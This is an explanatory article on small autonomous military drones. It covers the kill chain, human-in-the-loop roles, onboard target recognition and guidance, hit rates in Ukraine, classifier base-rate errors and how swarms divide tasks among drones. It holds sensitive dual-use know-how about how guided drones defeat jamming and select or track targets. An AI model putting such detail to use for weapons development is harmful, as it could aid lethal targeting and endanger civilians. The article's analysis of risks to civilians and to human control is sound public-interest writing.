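# Autonomous drones in military demonstrations: how machine decisions speed up operations and what that does to human control of force

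## Small autonomous drones, the steps of an attack and the meaning of tempo

A small autonomous drone is a light, cheap uncrewed aircraft that performs at least one task, such as steering or recognising objects, on its own. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, summarising a Bloomberg report, described a demonstration on a farm in Maryland in which an operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and gave each of five quadcopters (drones with four rotors) its own part of the tank to hit. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosive, flew the rest of the way by themselves and struck the tank's side one after another.

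The operator chose the tank and divided it into aim points, and software kept each aircraft on its aim point. Armed forces and companies are now changing how they divide this work between people and software, and much of the dispute about military drones is about how it should be divided.

### Drones, autonomy and swarms

The drones discussed here are small enough for soldiers to carry. *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive* (McElroy, 2026) describes a soldier with eight AI-enabled drones in one backpack. By contrast, the Global Hawk is a large reconnaissance drone that watches an area for many hours at a time. McElroy compares the small drones with guided missiles and quotes Lorenz Meier, whose software company Auterion ran the Maryland demonstration, as saying that they are "roughly 50-100 times cheaper". Meier sells them, so the figure needs some caution, but a force can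 plainly afford to lose a great many. Some of the small drones are loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target, destroying themselves.

A person can fly a small drone by remote control, watching its camera picture and steering it over a radio link. Automation carries out actions that someone has fixed in advance, such as holding a height, flying through set points or returning home if the link drops. A drone acts autonomously when its software chooses the next action from current sensor data, for example by changing course because the tank in its camera picture has started to move. There is no sharp line between automation and autonomy, and a drone can use all three kinds of control in one flight, so it is more useful to ask which tasks are autonomous than whether the drone is. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*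 also treats autonomy as a spectrum, based on how much control an operator has over how a weapon identifies, tracks and engages a target.

A swarm is several drones that share data and coordinate their actions. If ten pilots fly ten drones at the same trench and one crashes, the other nine keep to their courses until the pilots talk to each other. In a swarm, the drones exchange positions and tasks, and software can reassign a lost drone's target to another. The newsletter article *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes Ukrainian swarms, running software from the US start-up Swarmer, in which the drones decide among themselves which one attacks first and when.

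Companies tend to use the word "swarm" more loosely. In January 2026, Auterion (2026) announced a swarm strike in Florida in which one operator commanded three drones against three targets. A demonstration can show that one person can command several aircraft without showing that the aircraft coordinate with one another. In Maryland, the operator divided up the work.

### The six steps of an attack

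In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that by about 2025 armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object anywhere in the world. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the phrase became an unofficial slogan. The service later added "engage" and "assess", completing the six steps of what the military calls the kill chain. The fullest public account is in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) gives the same sequence for all the US services.

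Air staffs plan strikes on known targets, such as a bridge or a depot, 72 to 96 hours ahead and write them into a daily order. They use the kill chain for targets that appear after the order has gone out. These targets may be gone within minutes, so the staff may have only that long to complete all the steps described below. Small drones over a front line mostly encounter such targets.

**Find** is the step in which people notice a target. Commanders set priorities and decide where to look beforehand, and people then search video, photographs and radar pictures for anything that fits. The work is mostly visual search, but people must also judge whether a detection meets the commander's criteria or is clutter.

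**Fix.** Staff next identify the object and locate it accurately enough to aim at. In the U.S. Air Force, identification has three levels: staff establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle or aircraft it is, and then, when they can, what its operators intend, for instance from its movement relative to friendly troops. They also estimate how long it will stay open to attack. Software that a company says recognises tanks may therefore identify only the type of vehicle, without establishing whose tank it is or what the crew is about to do.

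**Track.** People must now keep the target in view continuously. If they lose it, they have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again first. This takes sustained attention, and staff must also prioritise, because a camera that follows one vehicle cannot search for others. Staff sometimes also play the recording backwards to trace a vehicle to the base it came from.

Most of the deliberation happens in the **target** step. Staff decide what effect they want, match an available weapon and aircraft to it, and estimate collateral damage (harm to nearby civilians and civilian property). They check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) and the list of places it must not strike. Then they ask someone with the authority for approval. The decision may also mean taking an aircraft away from another target, which requires judging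 which target matters more. According to the U.S. Air Force, this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

In the **engage** step, the staff confirm once more that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. If the drone is remotely piloted, the operator also steers it to the point of impact. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over the last stretch, so the operator no longer needs that skill, but a person still chooses the target.

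**Assess.** Finally, someone judges whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. In 2000 that meant reviewing the weapon's video up to the point where the picture broke up, then studying later images for secondary explosions or collapsed structures. This could be slow. After NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, experts had to visit the sites to count the Serb armoured vehicles destroyed, because some of the "vehicles" were decoys and Serb forces had dragged away some of the real wrecks.

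In the same campaign, U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed suspicious spots and sent the pictures to analysts at an air base in California. The analysts forwarded their findings to an operations centre in Vicenza, Italy, where staff decided whether to strike and passed the details to aircraft waiting near the target. The process sometimes took as little as 12 minutes, and much of that time was spent passing information from one group of people to the next.

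An aircraft that can both detect and attack a target removes many of those hand-overs. The U.S. Air Force notes that the find and fix steps may then happen almost simultaneously, and that the target and engage steps may go ahead without lengthy coordination and approval. A small armed drone with onboard recognition software is this type of aircraft. Even a slow one can shorten the chain because it spends less time waiting for people, but people used some of that time to check the no-strike list.

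### Tempo and Boyd's loop

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. Suppose a missile crew needs ten minutes to fire, pack up and drive off. An air force whose best cycle takes 12 minutes will bomb an empty field every time. If it cuts the cycle to nine minutes, it will start to hit launchers, but if the crew then learns to leave in eight, it will miss again. General John Jumper, who headed the US Air Force's Air Combat Command in 2000, set the goal at "single-digit minutes" from the order to look until the bombs landed.

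John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the idea of war as a contest between decision cycles from the 1970s onwards, mostly in briefings. He called the cycle observe, orient, decide, act, or OODA. A side that completes the cycle faster acts while its opponent is still reacting to a situation that has already changed, so the opponent's responses suit the current situation less and less.

Boyd's diagram of the loop in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the published collection of his briefings, is more complicated than the four-step circle in popular accounts. Observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and feedback from the observer's earlier actions. It feeds orientation, the process of interpreting what has been observed, in which Boyd included cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis. Orientation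 feeds decision, which he also labelled "hypothesis", and decision feeds action, which he labelled "test". On this view, a decision is a guess about how the world will respond, and acting on it shows whether the guess was right.

Two further arrows, which Boyd marked "implicit guidance and control", explain why he thought orientation mattered as much as speed. One runs from orientation back to observation, because what people already believe directs what they look for. The other runs from orientation straight to action and skips the decision. An experienced pilot who recognises a manoeuvre responds without weighing options, and much of the speed comes from this. The same shortcut lets a bad orientation do damage quickly. A staff that has mistaken a retreating column for an attacking one can go round the loop very quickly and be wrong at every step, at least until feedback corrects the mistake.

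The kill chain fits this loop fairly well. Finding and tracking supply observations. Fixing a target is part of orientation, and so is the guidance commanders issue beforehand. The target step is the decision, engagement is the action, and assessment is the feedback. Software can speed up every one of these, but its equivalent of orientation consists largely of the examples developers used to train it and the rules people set before the flight. A surprise on the battlefield may not change either until somebody revises them.

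### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" is also used to describe a person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises individual attacks once the system is running.

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous one can engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to a type the Pentagon calls operator-supervised. The match is only approximate, because an operator may select "a particular formation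 of enemy tanks" as a group, and the weapon may then pick among its members without separate approval for each.

These labels suit single steps better than whole machines. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate with one another while an operator watches, so the person is on the loop for the find, fix and track steps. For the attack, the person is in the loop, because the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. Anduril has marketed the system as having an "operator on the loop", and the aircraft could carry out the entire cycle alone. The system remains semi-autonomous because of a decision about how to use it. According to RTVI, Meier similarly said that a person currently has to confirm a target picked by the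 AI in Auterion's system, but that it would be technically possible to build one that doesn't need the confirmation.

Weapons that need no such confirmation existed before the current debate about them. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But a radar can be detected by its transmissions, whereas a truck or a soldier has to be distinguished from other trucks and other people. Even when a drone selects its own target, a person may have exercised judgement earlier. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected its own target while relying on a map drawn by a person.

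### Why armed forces want the shift

Jamming is the most immediate reason for onboard guidance. Electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio links and satellite navigation, can cut the video a remote pilot depends on, often just as the drone nears its target. Meier told McElroy that with onboard guidance, a human operator still chooses the target, but the drone hits it even if the picture disappears, when a human pilot would have lost it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the US company AeroVironment, could likewise pursue a selected target after losing the data link. But once the link is gone, the operator can no longer call off the attack.

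Trained pilots are also in short supply, and if every drone needs its own pilot, their number limits how many drones can fly, however cheap the aircraft become. Aviation Week's *AeroVironment Aims To Command The Drone Swarm* (2023) called the one-to-one ratio unwieldy and described soldiers handling several controllers at once. The journalist John Biggs writes that Auterion wants swarms to grow without a large pool of specialist pilots.

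Defence against drones is another reason to seek faster decisions. A crew that has to spot, identify and shoot at each incoming aircraft in turn will run out of time when enough of them arrive together. Meier proposes countering a drone attack with another swarm. He is an interested party here too, but the Pentagon's leadership is also worried about pace. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026. He told the troops at Quantico, Virginia, that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it."

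## How a drone recognises and follows a target on its own

Onboard guidance lets a drone finish an attack after jamming has cut its video link. The software uses camera images to steer the aircraft. With some additions, the same software can also propose a target to a person or choose one itself.

### From camera picture to movement

To a computer, a camera picture is a grid of numbers, and nothing in the grid marks where a truck ends and a hedge begins. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* divides target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote the report in early 2025 from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

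During detection, the software searches each picture for regions that may contain an object of interest. It usually does this with a convolutional neural network, a program that passes small filters across the picture. The first filters respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels below a flat hull. Engineers show the network many pictures in which people have marked the vehicles, and a training procedure adjusts the filters until the network's output agrees with the marks, so engineers don't write the filters by hand.

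Classification attaches a label such as "tank" or "truck" to each region, together with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" means that the region looks much more like the training pictures of tanks than like those of anything else on the network's list of labels. The score can be read as a 90% chance that the object is a tank only if the developers have checked the scores against known outcomes in similar conditions. If the list has no entry for farm machinery, the network can label a combine harvester as a military vehicle or give it no label.

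Somebody also has to set a threshold below which the software discards a detection. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more real vehicles.

Tracking links the detections in successive frames, so that the software treats the truck in one frame as the same truck from a moment earlier. It estimates from the truck's recent movement where to look next, which helps when a tree hides the truck for a second. Tracking also filters out some false alarms, because a shadow that resembles a vehicle in one frame will probably not do so in the next ten. It does not filter out an inflatable tank, which resembles a real one in every frame.

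The flight software then uses the tracked position to steer. If the target drifts left in the picture, the software turns the aircraft left, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS such a system. The pilot finds a moving truck and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck while another flies the drone. A separate neural network keeps refining the truck's outline.

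Onboard software has an advantage over a remote pilot partly because it does not have to wait for a radio signal to travel to a person and back. According to CSIS, a pilot's video can lag by two to three seconds. A truck at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering at a place the truck has already left.

A drone can follow an object without recognising it. Once a person has marked a patch of the picture, a tracker can follow that patch whether it shows a tank or an ambulance. This is one reason to be somewhat cautious about the phrase "AI drone". The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, lists terminal guidance and image recognition among the specific, predictable tasks that machine learning can do with little processing power, and it treats drones that run fully on AI as something developers are still working towards.

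### Three ways to divide the choice

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. They discuss "last mile targeting", where software takes over at the end of a flight, separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. The distinction matters because a video of a drone hitting a vehicle by itself could come from any of three different arrangements.

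In the simplest arrangement, a person picks the target and the drone follows it. Auterion demonstrated this in Maryland with five chalk-carrying quadcopters, as Bloomberg reported in August 2026. According to *Bloomberg: Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька*, InternetUA's Ukrainian translation of the report, the operator waited until the drones had taken off and formed a V. He then zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone's camera, selected five groups of pixels on a working 1984 British tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed a single button. Over about the last 200 metres, each drone tracked its own group of pixels, and the drones would have followed the tank if it had driven off.

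The operator chose the tank and the aim points and decided to attack, while the software flew the drone. This procedure did not require the software to establish that the object was a tank or whose tank it was.

Ukrainian crews use a similar procedure in combat. With VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, the pilot flies to the area, looks for a target and confirms it by eye before switching on the lock. The drone then makes its final descent on its own, though the pilot can still steer it slightly if the radio link survives, for instance towards thinner armour.

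In a second arrangement, the drone proposes a target and a person confirms it. The Pentagon tried this in June 2026 under Swarm Forge, its competition to develop autonomous drone swarms. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some proposed attacks on white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operation area, and the commanders rejected these proposals. According to InternetUA, a defence official thought the software had reverted to an older pattern, because developers had trained it to pick out white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

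In that trial the machine took over the search, but the commanders had to confirm every target. They were therefore in the loop in the ordinary sense, although the official described them as neither quite in it nor quite out of it. The safeguard worked in June, but it depends on how well a person can check the machine's proposals, which gets harder when there is less time.

Finally, a drone can pick its own target within limits that people have set in advance. The Swedish drone that Amir reported on in September 2026 did this in a flight that January. Scaleout Systems, a start-up founded by researchers from Uppsala University, supplied the recognition software, and BAE Systems Bofors supplied the loitering munition. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, detected and located the potential targets,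 ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio contact.

People had drawn the map, set the mission's parameters and started it, and a pilot stood by to take over, but nobody had to approve the attack on that particular vehicle. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ*, the drone chose the most valuable target using priorities that people had given it. In effect, people decided what kind of vehicle to destroy and where, and the software found one.

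The standby pilot is a limited safeguard because he can intervene only while he has a link to the aircraft, and the drone is designed to operate without one. Under heavy jamming, he may be unable to intervene at any point after launch.

### Use and hit rates in Ukraine

Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have carried out about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. This is a company claim, and a spokesman for the Ukrainian armed forces told Bloomberg that he could not comment on it. Meier says that only hundreds of strikes used automatic target recognition, in which the software helps to identify the target. By his figures, then, most of the 6,000 appear to have used the simplest arrangement, in which a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch. The drones flew singly, without coordinating as a swarm.

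Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc*, which relays an Auterion press release, gives another company figure of more than 30,000 guidance modules delivered to Ukraine, with 33,000 planned by the end of 2025. Dividing the earlier figure by this one does not show that one module in five ended in a strike, because some modules may be in storage, others may have been lost with drones that never reached a target, and crews may not report every strike.

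These numbers are small beside Ukraine's drone production. CSIS counts 10,000 drones with AI features among the nearly two million that Ukraine bought or built in 2024, or about 0.5%. Bondar warned that the true total might be much higher, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and she estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of their 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. That would have been roughly a million aircraft, but an estimate of what the armed forces wanted is weak evidence of how many AI-guided drones their units received.

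The hit rates in the CSIS study show why they wanted so many. The last column below gives the average number of drones a crew needs for one hit, which is 1/*p* if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*.

| How the drone flies the last stretch | Missions that succeed, according to CSIS | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, most missions | 10–15% | 7 to 10 |
| By hand, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2 to 3 |
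| With autonomous guidance | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

The arithmetic is consistent with what crews and manufacturers told CSIS, that guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The success rate rises about fivefold or more compared with an ordinary pilot's, and roughly doubles compared with a very good pilot's. CSIS summarises the improvement as three to four times, which fits best if hand-flown drones succeed about 20% of the time, the top of the range in its summary. Guidance seems to help mainly by letting average pilots do what only the best could do before, and training on these systems can take as little as 30 minutes to a day.

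The exact percentages are uncertain. They come from interviews, and some of the people interviewed sell the modules. Commanders may give guided drones to their better crews or save them for easier or more valuable targets, and either habit would distort the comparison. The rates also depend on whether they count every drone that takes off or only those that get close enough to lock on. Breaking Defense gives the same ratio of three or four to one, but its article relies on Bondar, so it is not a second measurement. The direction of the effect is much easier to believe, because portable jammers protect a vehicle only out to a few hundred metres, and a drone that has locked on from further away no longer needs the link.

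Operators told CSIS that guided drones land within a "reasonable impact radius", so they are likely to hit a tank or a trench, though not necessarily at its weakest point. The drone may disable the tank without destroying it. A radius that is reasonable for a trench in a field may not be reasonable for a car in a street, where bystanders could be hurt.

In early 2025 CSIS found no full autonomy in the war. Systems that could work without direct human control usually did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has since "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", citing Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted V2U drones.

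On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, citing The New York Times, reports that operators sent the drone to the station and that software selected the target in the last part of the flight. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded before reaching its target. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

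The account comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Investigators had found computing modules in drones of this kind, but no antennas for remote control. One module held unencrypted data, including pictures of terrain and code listing the categories of object to attack. This is fairly strong evidence that no pilot was flying the drone, but weaker evidence of what the software identified in the final seconds.

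In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous", a label that fits the last stretch of the flight better than the whole attack. People chose a petrol station in a city, and the software chose an object there. On the available evidence, the software may have recognised its target correctly, and the drone may have failed only at steering. Much of the danger to civilians came from the choice of location, which people had made.

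### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

When software does the searching, its error rate has to be judged against the number of objects it examines. In an invented example, a drone surveys an area containing 1,000 objects, mostly cars, tractors and sheds, and 10 of them are military vehicles. Its classifier seems to perform well, finding 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flagging only 2% of everything else.

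Of the 10 military vehicles, the drone finds 9.5 on average. Of the other 990 objects, it flags 2%, or 19.8. That makes about 29 alarms, and the share of them that is right is

9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 0.32

or about a third. The other two thirds are tractors and family cars. The classifier has not malfunctioned. Military vehicles are rare in this area, so a small error rate applied to a great many harmless objects produces more alarms than a high success rate applied to a few tanks. Statisticians call the share of real targets among all the objects, here 1%, the base rate.

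The same classifier labels about 980 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. A commander therefore learns very little from an accuracy figure without also knowing the false-alarm rate and roughly how common real targets are where the drone will fly. In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 2% to about 0.1% for nine in ten alarms to be right.

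Changing the area can help almost as much as improving the software. Suppose a planner draws a boundary that leaves out 900 of the civilian objects and keeps all 10 military vehicles. The drone now wrongly flags 2% of 90 objects, or 1.8, and about 84% of its alarms are right. The human-drawn map in the Swedish test mattered because a good map can exclude many civilian objects before the drone takes off. This helps only if the planner knows the area, civilians do not drive into it afterwards, and the software rules out objects beyond the boundary. In the Swarm Forge trial in June, some drones proposed the white pickups as targets even though they were outside the boundary.

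When a person picks the target first, as in Maryland, this arithmetic does not apply to the software. The person searches the 1,000 objects instead, and people also make errors.

### Where recognition fails

Errors in war are not random, as the example assumes, because the enemy tries to cause them. Both sides in Ukraine put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS says in its study's summary that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but says elsewhere in the study that decoys confuse both algorithms and human operators. Both can be true at different times. A network trained on last month's decoys may spot them better than a tired soldier does, until the enemy paints the next batch differently. CSIS's interviewees accordingly described constant retraining on new footage.

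The Florida strike that Auterion announced in January 2026 shows that guidance depends little on whether the target is real. The drones destroyed all three of their targets, which were inflatable tanks. An operator had designated them, so the software made no mistake, but it would have done the same if an enemy had put them there to waste ammunition.

Camouflage causes the opposite error, in which the software misses a vehicle. The Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team, which builds recognition software for drone footage, tests for this with pictures that were not used in training. They show a given tank in different colours, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net. New pictures are needed because a network can do very well on its training pictures by relying on accidental details, such as the colour of the mud. The team also found that several small networks, each trained for one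 kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

Fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective. Radar and acoustic sensors can partly compensate, but they also have limits. Scaleout says it has flown a strike demonstration in snow at −18°C. This is useful evidence of how the system performs in the cold and over snow-covered ground, but fog may completely hide the details that the network relies on.

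A network that works well in one setting can perform poorly in another. The Avengers team first trained its software on footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads as Russian columns drove down them in 2022. After the Russians withdrew from the north and the fighting moved to open country, the team had to use drone footage instead. This showed vehicles from above, at different sizes and resolutions, and the old networks became much less useful. The white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial were probably a similar failure, in which a feature that was a good clue in a desert was useless in an American car park.

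Developers answer that they can retrain the software quickly. 24 Kanal's *Шведский стартап разработал малую ИИ-модель для автономного распознавания и атаки целей дронами* reports that Scaleout's software, if trained in a desert, can be adapted to a city within a day using new sensor data. Even if this holds in combat, somebody first has to notice that the model no longer fits, and the drone flies with the old model until the update is ready. Fast updates also make testing harder. In June 2026 Scaleout tried out units that kept training after losing contact with the central laboratory. If the software changes in the field, the drone attacks with a version that nobody has tested.

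Better pictures and faster retraining would reduce all of these errors, but they would help less with civilian vehicles in military use. Soldiers on both sides drive ordinary pickups and vans, and CSIS describes a Ukrainian system, ZIR, that can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. The network can correctly classify an object as a minivan, but that doesn't establish whether the van carries ammunition or a family. A person would usually judge that from other evidence, such as where the van came from, who loaded it or what an intercepted call mentioned. An extra sensor sometimes helps. With a good thermal camera, an operator can tell whether somebody has driven a vehicle recently or abandoned it, but not who was driving.

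The difficulty is greater with people. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. ZIR's list includes the category "infantry", which covers both a soldier aiming a rifle and one who wants to surrender. Developers could train a network to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, and that might save some lives. But a wounded soldier lying still in a ditch can look exactly like an unhurt one hiding there, and if the image shows no difference, more training won't enable the network to tell them apart.

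Remote pilots face the same limits, often with poor analogue video, but they can wait, circle, ask someone else and remember that a soldier threw away his weapon a minute ago. CSIS opens its study with a captured Russian soldier who saw "only drones" on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A soldier in his position may be able to surrender only to the person watching through a drone's camera, and nobody is watching once the drone guides itself without a link.

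### The case for guided drones

Supporters of onboard guidance can reasonably reply that the realistic alternative in Ukraine is a drone that a person flies by hand through jamming, and that most of those fail. If 15% of hand-flown drones and 75% of guided ones succeed, both within the CSIS ranges, crews flying by hand need about 100 drones to hit 15 targets, and the other 85 come down with their explosives in places nobody chose. With guidance, they need 20 drones, and five go astray. In a village where people still live, that difference could matter more than any of the recognition errors above.

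The reply is convincing where a person has chosen the target and examined it properly. But it depends on the force stopping at 15 targets. If guidance makes each hit cheaper, commanders may well attack more often, and the number of stray drones could rise again.

It does not extend to drones that pick their own targets, because guidance raises the success rate of mistaken attacks as much as that of correct ones. If the drones attacked all 29 objects that set off alarms in the earlier example, a 15% success rate would mean about four hits, three of them on objects that are not military. A 75% success rate would mean 22 hits, 15 of them on objects that are not military. A person who checked the alarms first and rejected the false ones would prevent nearly all of these mistaken hits, provided there was time to look at 29 pictures.

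## How one operator directs a group of drones

One person can check 29 pictures from a single drone if there is enough time. With ten drones in the air, the same person cannot steer each aircraft or watch every camera. Instead, the operator gives the group an order, such as to search a village, and software works out which drone does what, which engineers call task allocation. The number of drones one person can direct depends partly on how well the software does this and on how much attention each drone still needs afterwards.

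### How a group divides its work

With central assignment, one computer keeps a list of drones and tasks and matches them. A team led by the US company Raytheon BBN built such a program, called a dispatcher, for the US military research programme OFFSET, which held its final field experiment in 2021. When the operator orders a search of a building, the dispatcher picks nearby vehicles with suitable cameras (Adams, Hamell and Walker, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). The operator can also choose specific vehicles, which gives more control but takes longer.

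A group can also have a leader and followers. The followers keep their places relative to the leader, or fly where it directs them, so the operator mainly has to direct one aircraft. The operator in Maryland did this through the lead drone's camera. The arrangement needs little communication, but if the leader crashes, the others have no directions until the software makes one of them the new leader or a person intervenes.

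In an auction, the software on each drone calculates what a task would require of that drone, for instance in flying time, and sends the result as a bid. The lowest bid wins. Northrop Grumman, which also built a swarm for OFFSET, based bids on a robot's distance from the task, its battery and its condition, and a central program collected the bids and assigned the tasks. In a decentralised auction, the drones send their bids to one another and each works out the winner by the same rule, so the group can carry on without a central computer. Northrop's team preferred the central auction, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), because it made clear which robots would take a task and put less traffic on the radio network.

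Suppose three drones use an auction to divide up the search of a wood, a farm and a quarry. Each drone bids the number of minutes it would need to reach each place.

| | Wood | Farm | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Drone C | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Suppose the software accepts the lowest bid in the table, crosses out that drone and that area, and repeats. Drone C wins the quarry at 3 minutes, drone A wins the wood at 4, and drone B is left with the farm at 9, for a total flying time of 16 minutes. If A went to the farm and B to the wood, the total would be 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 minutes, and all three searches would be under way after five minutes instead of nine. The auction doesn't find this assignment because it gives A its shortest flight without checking what that leaves for B. A computer that has all nine bids can compare the six possible assignments and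 find the better one.

Suppose the drones follow the auction's result, each search takes ten minutes, and drone C crashes two minutes after take-off. Northrop's robots regularly broadcast a "heartbeat", a short message with their position, battery level and current job. When C's heartbeats stop, the software puts the quarry up for auction again. Drone A will finish the wood at minute 14 and needs eight minutes to fly to the quarry, so it can start there at minute 22. Drone B will finish the farm at minute 19 and needs four minutes, so it can start at minute 23, and A wins. The group searches all three areas without help from the operator, but it starts on the quarry 19 minutes late. The operator might have preferred to pull A off the wood at once because the quarry mattered more, but the software can account for that only if somebody has entered how much each area matters.

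A split network is harder to deal with. If drone C flies behind a hill, A and B stop receiving its heartbeats, just as they would if it had crashed. They hold the same auction, and A later flies to a quarry that C has already searched. C's software, having heard nothing from A and B, may also treat them as lost and send C on to the wood and the farm.

A repeated search wastes some battery. In an attack, the same fault could send a second drone at a vehicle that the first has already hit, perhaps while people are pulling out the wounded. The software can wait longer before it reassigns a silent drone's task, but if the drone has crashed, its task stays undone for longer. Central assignment avoids the duplicate auctions, but any drone that cannot reach the central computer gets no new orders.

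### How many drones one person can manage

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably well after the operator stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

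fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to nine others during those 90 seconds. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can direct, is therefore 90/10 + 1 = 10. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out drops to 90/30 + 1 = 4.

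Interaction time is mostly thinking time. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to deal with next, working out what situation it is in, planning what it should do and giving the command. With more robots, choosing takes longer and the operator has more time to forget what each one was doing. Interaction time measured with one or two drones will therefore give too high a fan-out for a large group. If having ten drones raises interaction time from 10 seconds to 15, the operator can manage only seven.

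In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested a version of the formula with simulated robots. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, each with 18 robots available. Robots that stopped at every obstacle gave an average fan-out of 1.5. Robots that bounced off obstacles reached 2.9, and robots that planned a way round them reached 5.1, or 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. All of them used the same interface, and the calculated effort per interaction did not differ significantly between them. These results support the formula well in this setting, although the robots never crashed, broke down or faced an enemy.

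When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because each robot reached its next problem sooner. Faster military drones should likewise reduce the number one operator can direct, unless the software also handles more of the problems by itself. Trust also affected the results. People often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or gave it only short journeys, so they left robots alone for less time than the robots could have run unaided.

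The formula assumes that robots work separately, which Crandall and Cummings (2007) made explicit in a later model of operator capacity. That assumption holds less well for a swarm, where one command can move many drones and one failure can disrupt several. For OFFSET, researchers built an interface on which the user draws where the robots should gather, and the robots spread out to match the drawing. According to *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the command goes to the whole swarm, so drawing it need not take more effort for 50 robots than for five. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to name one manageable swarm size for all purposes, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

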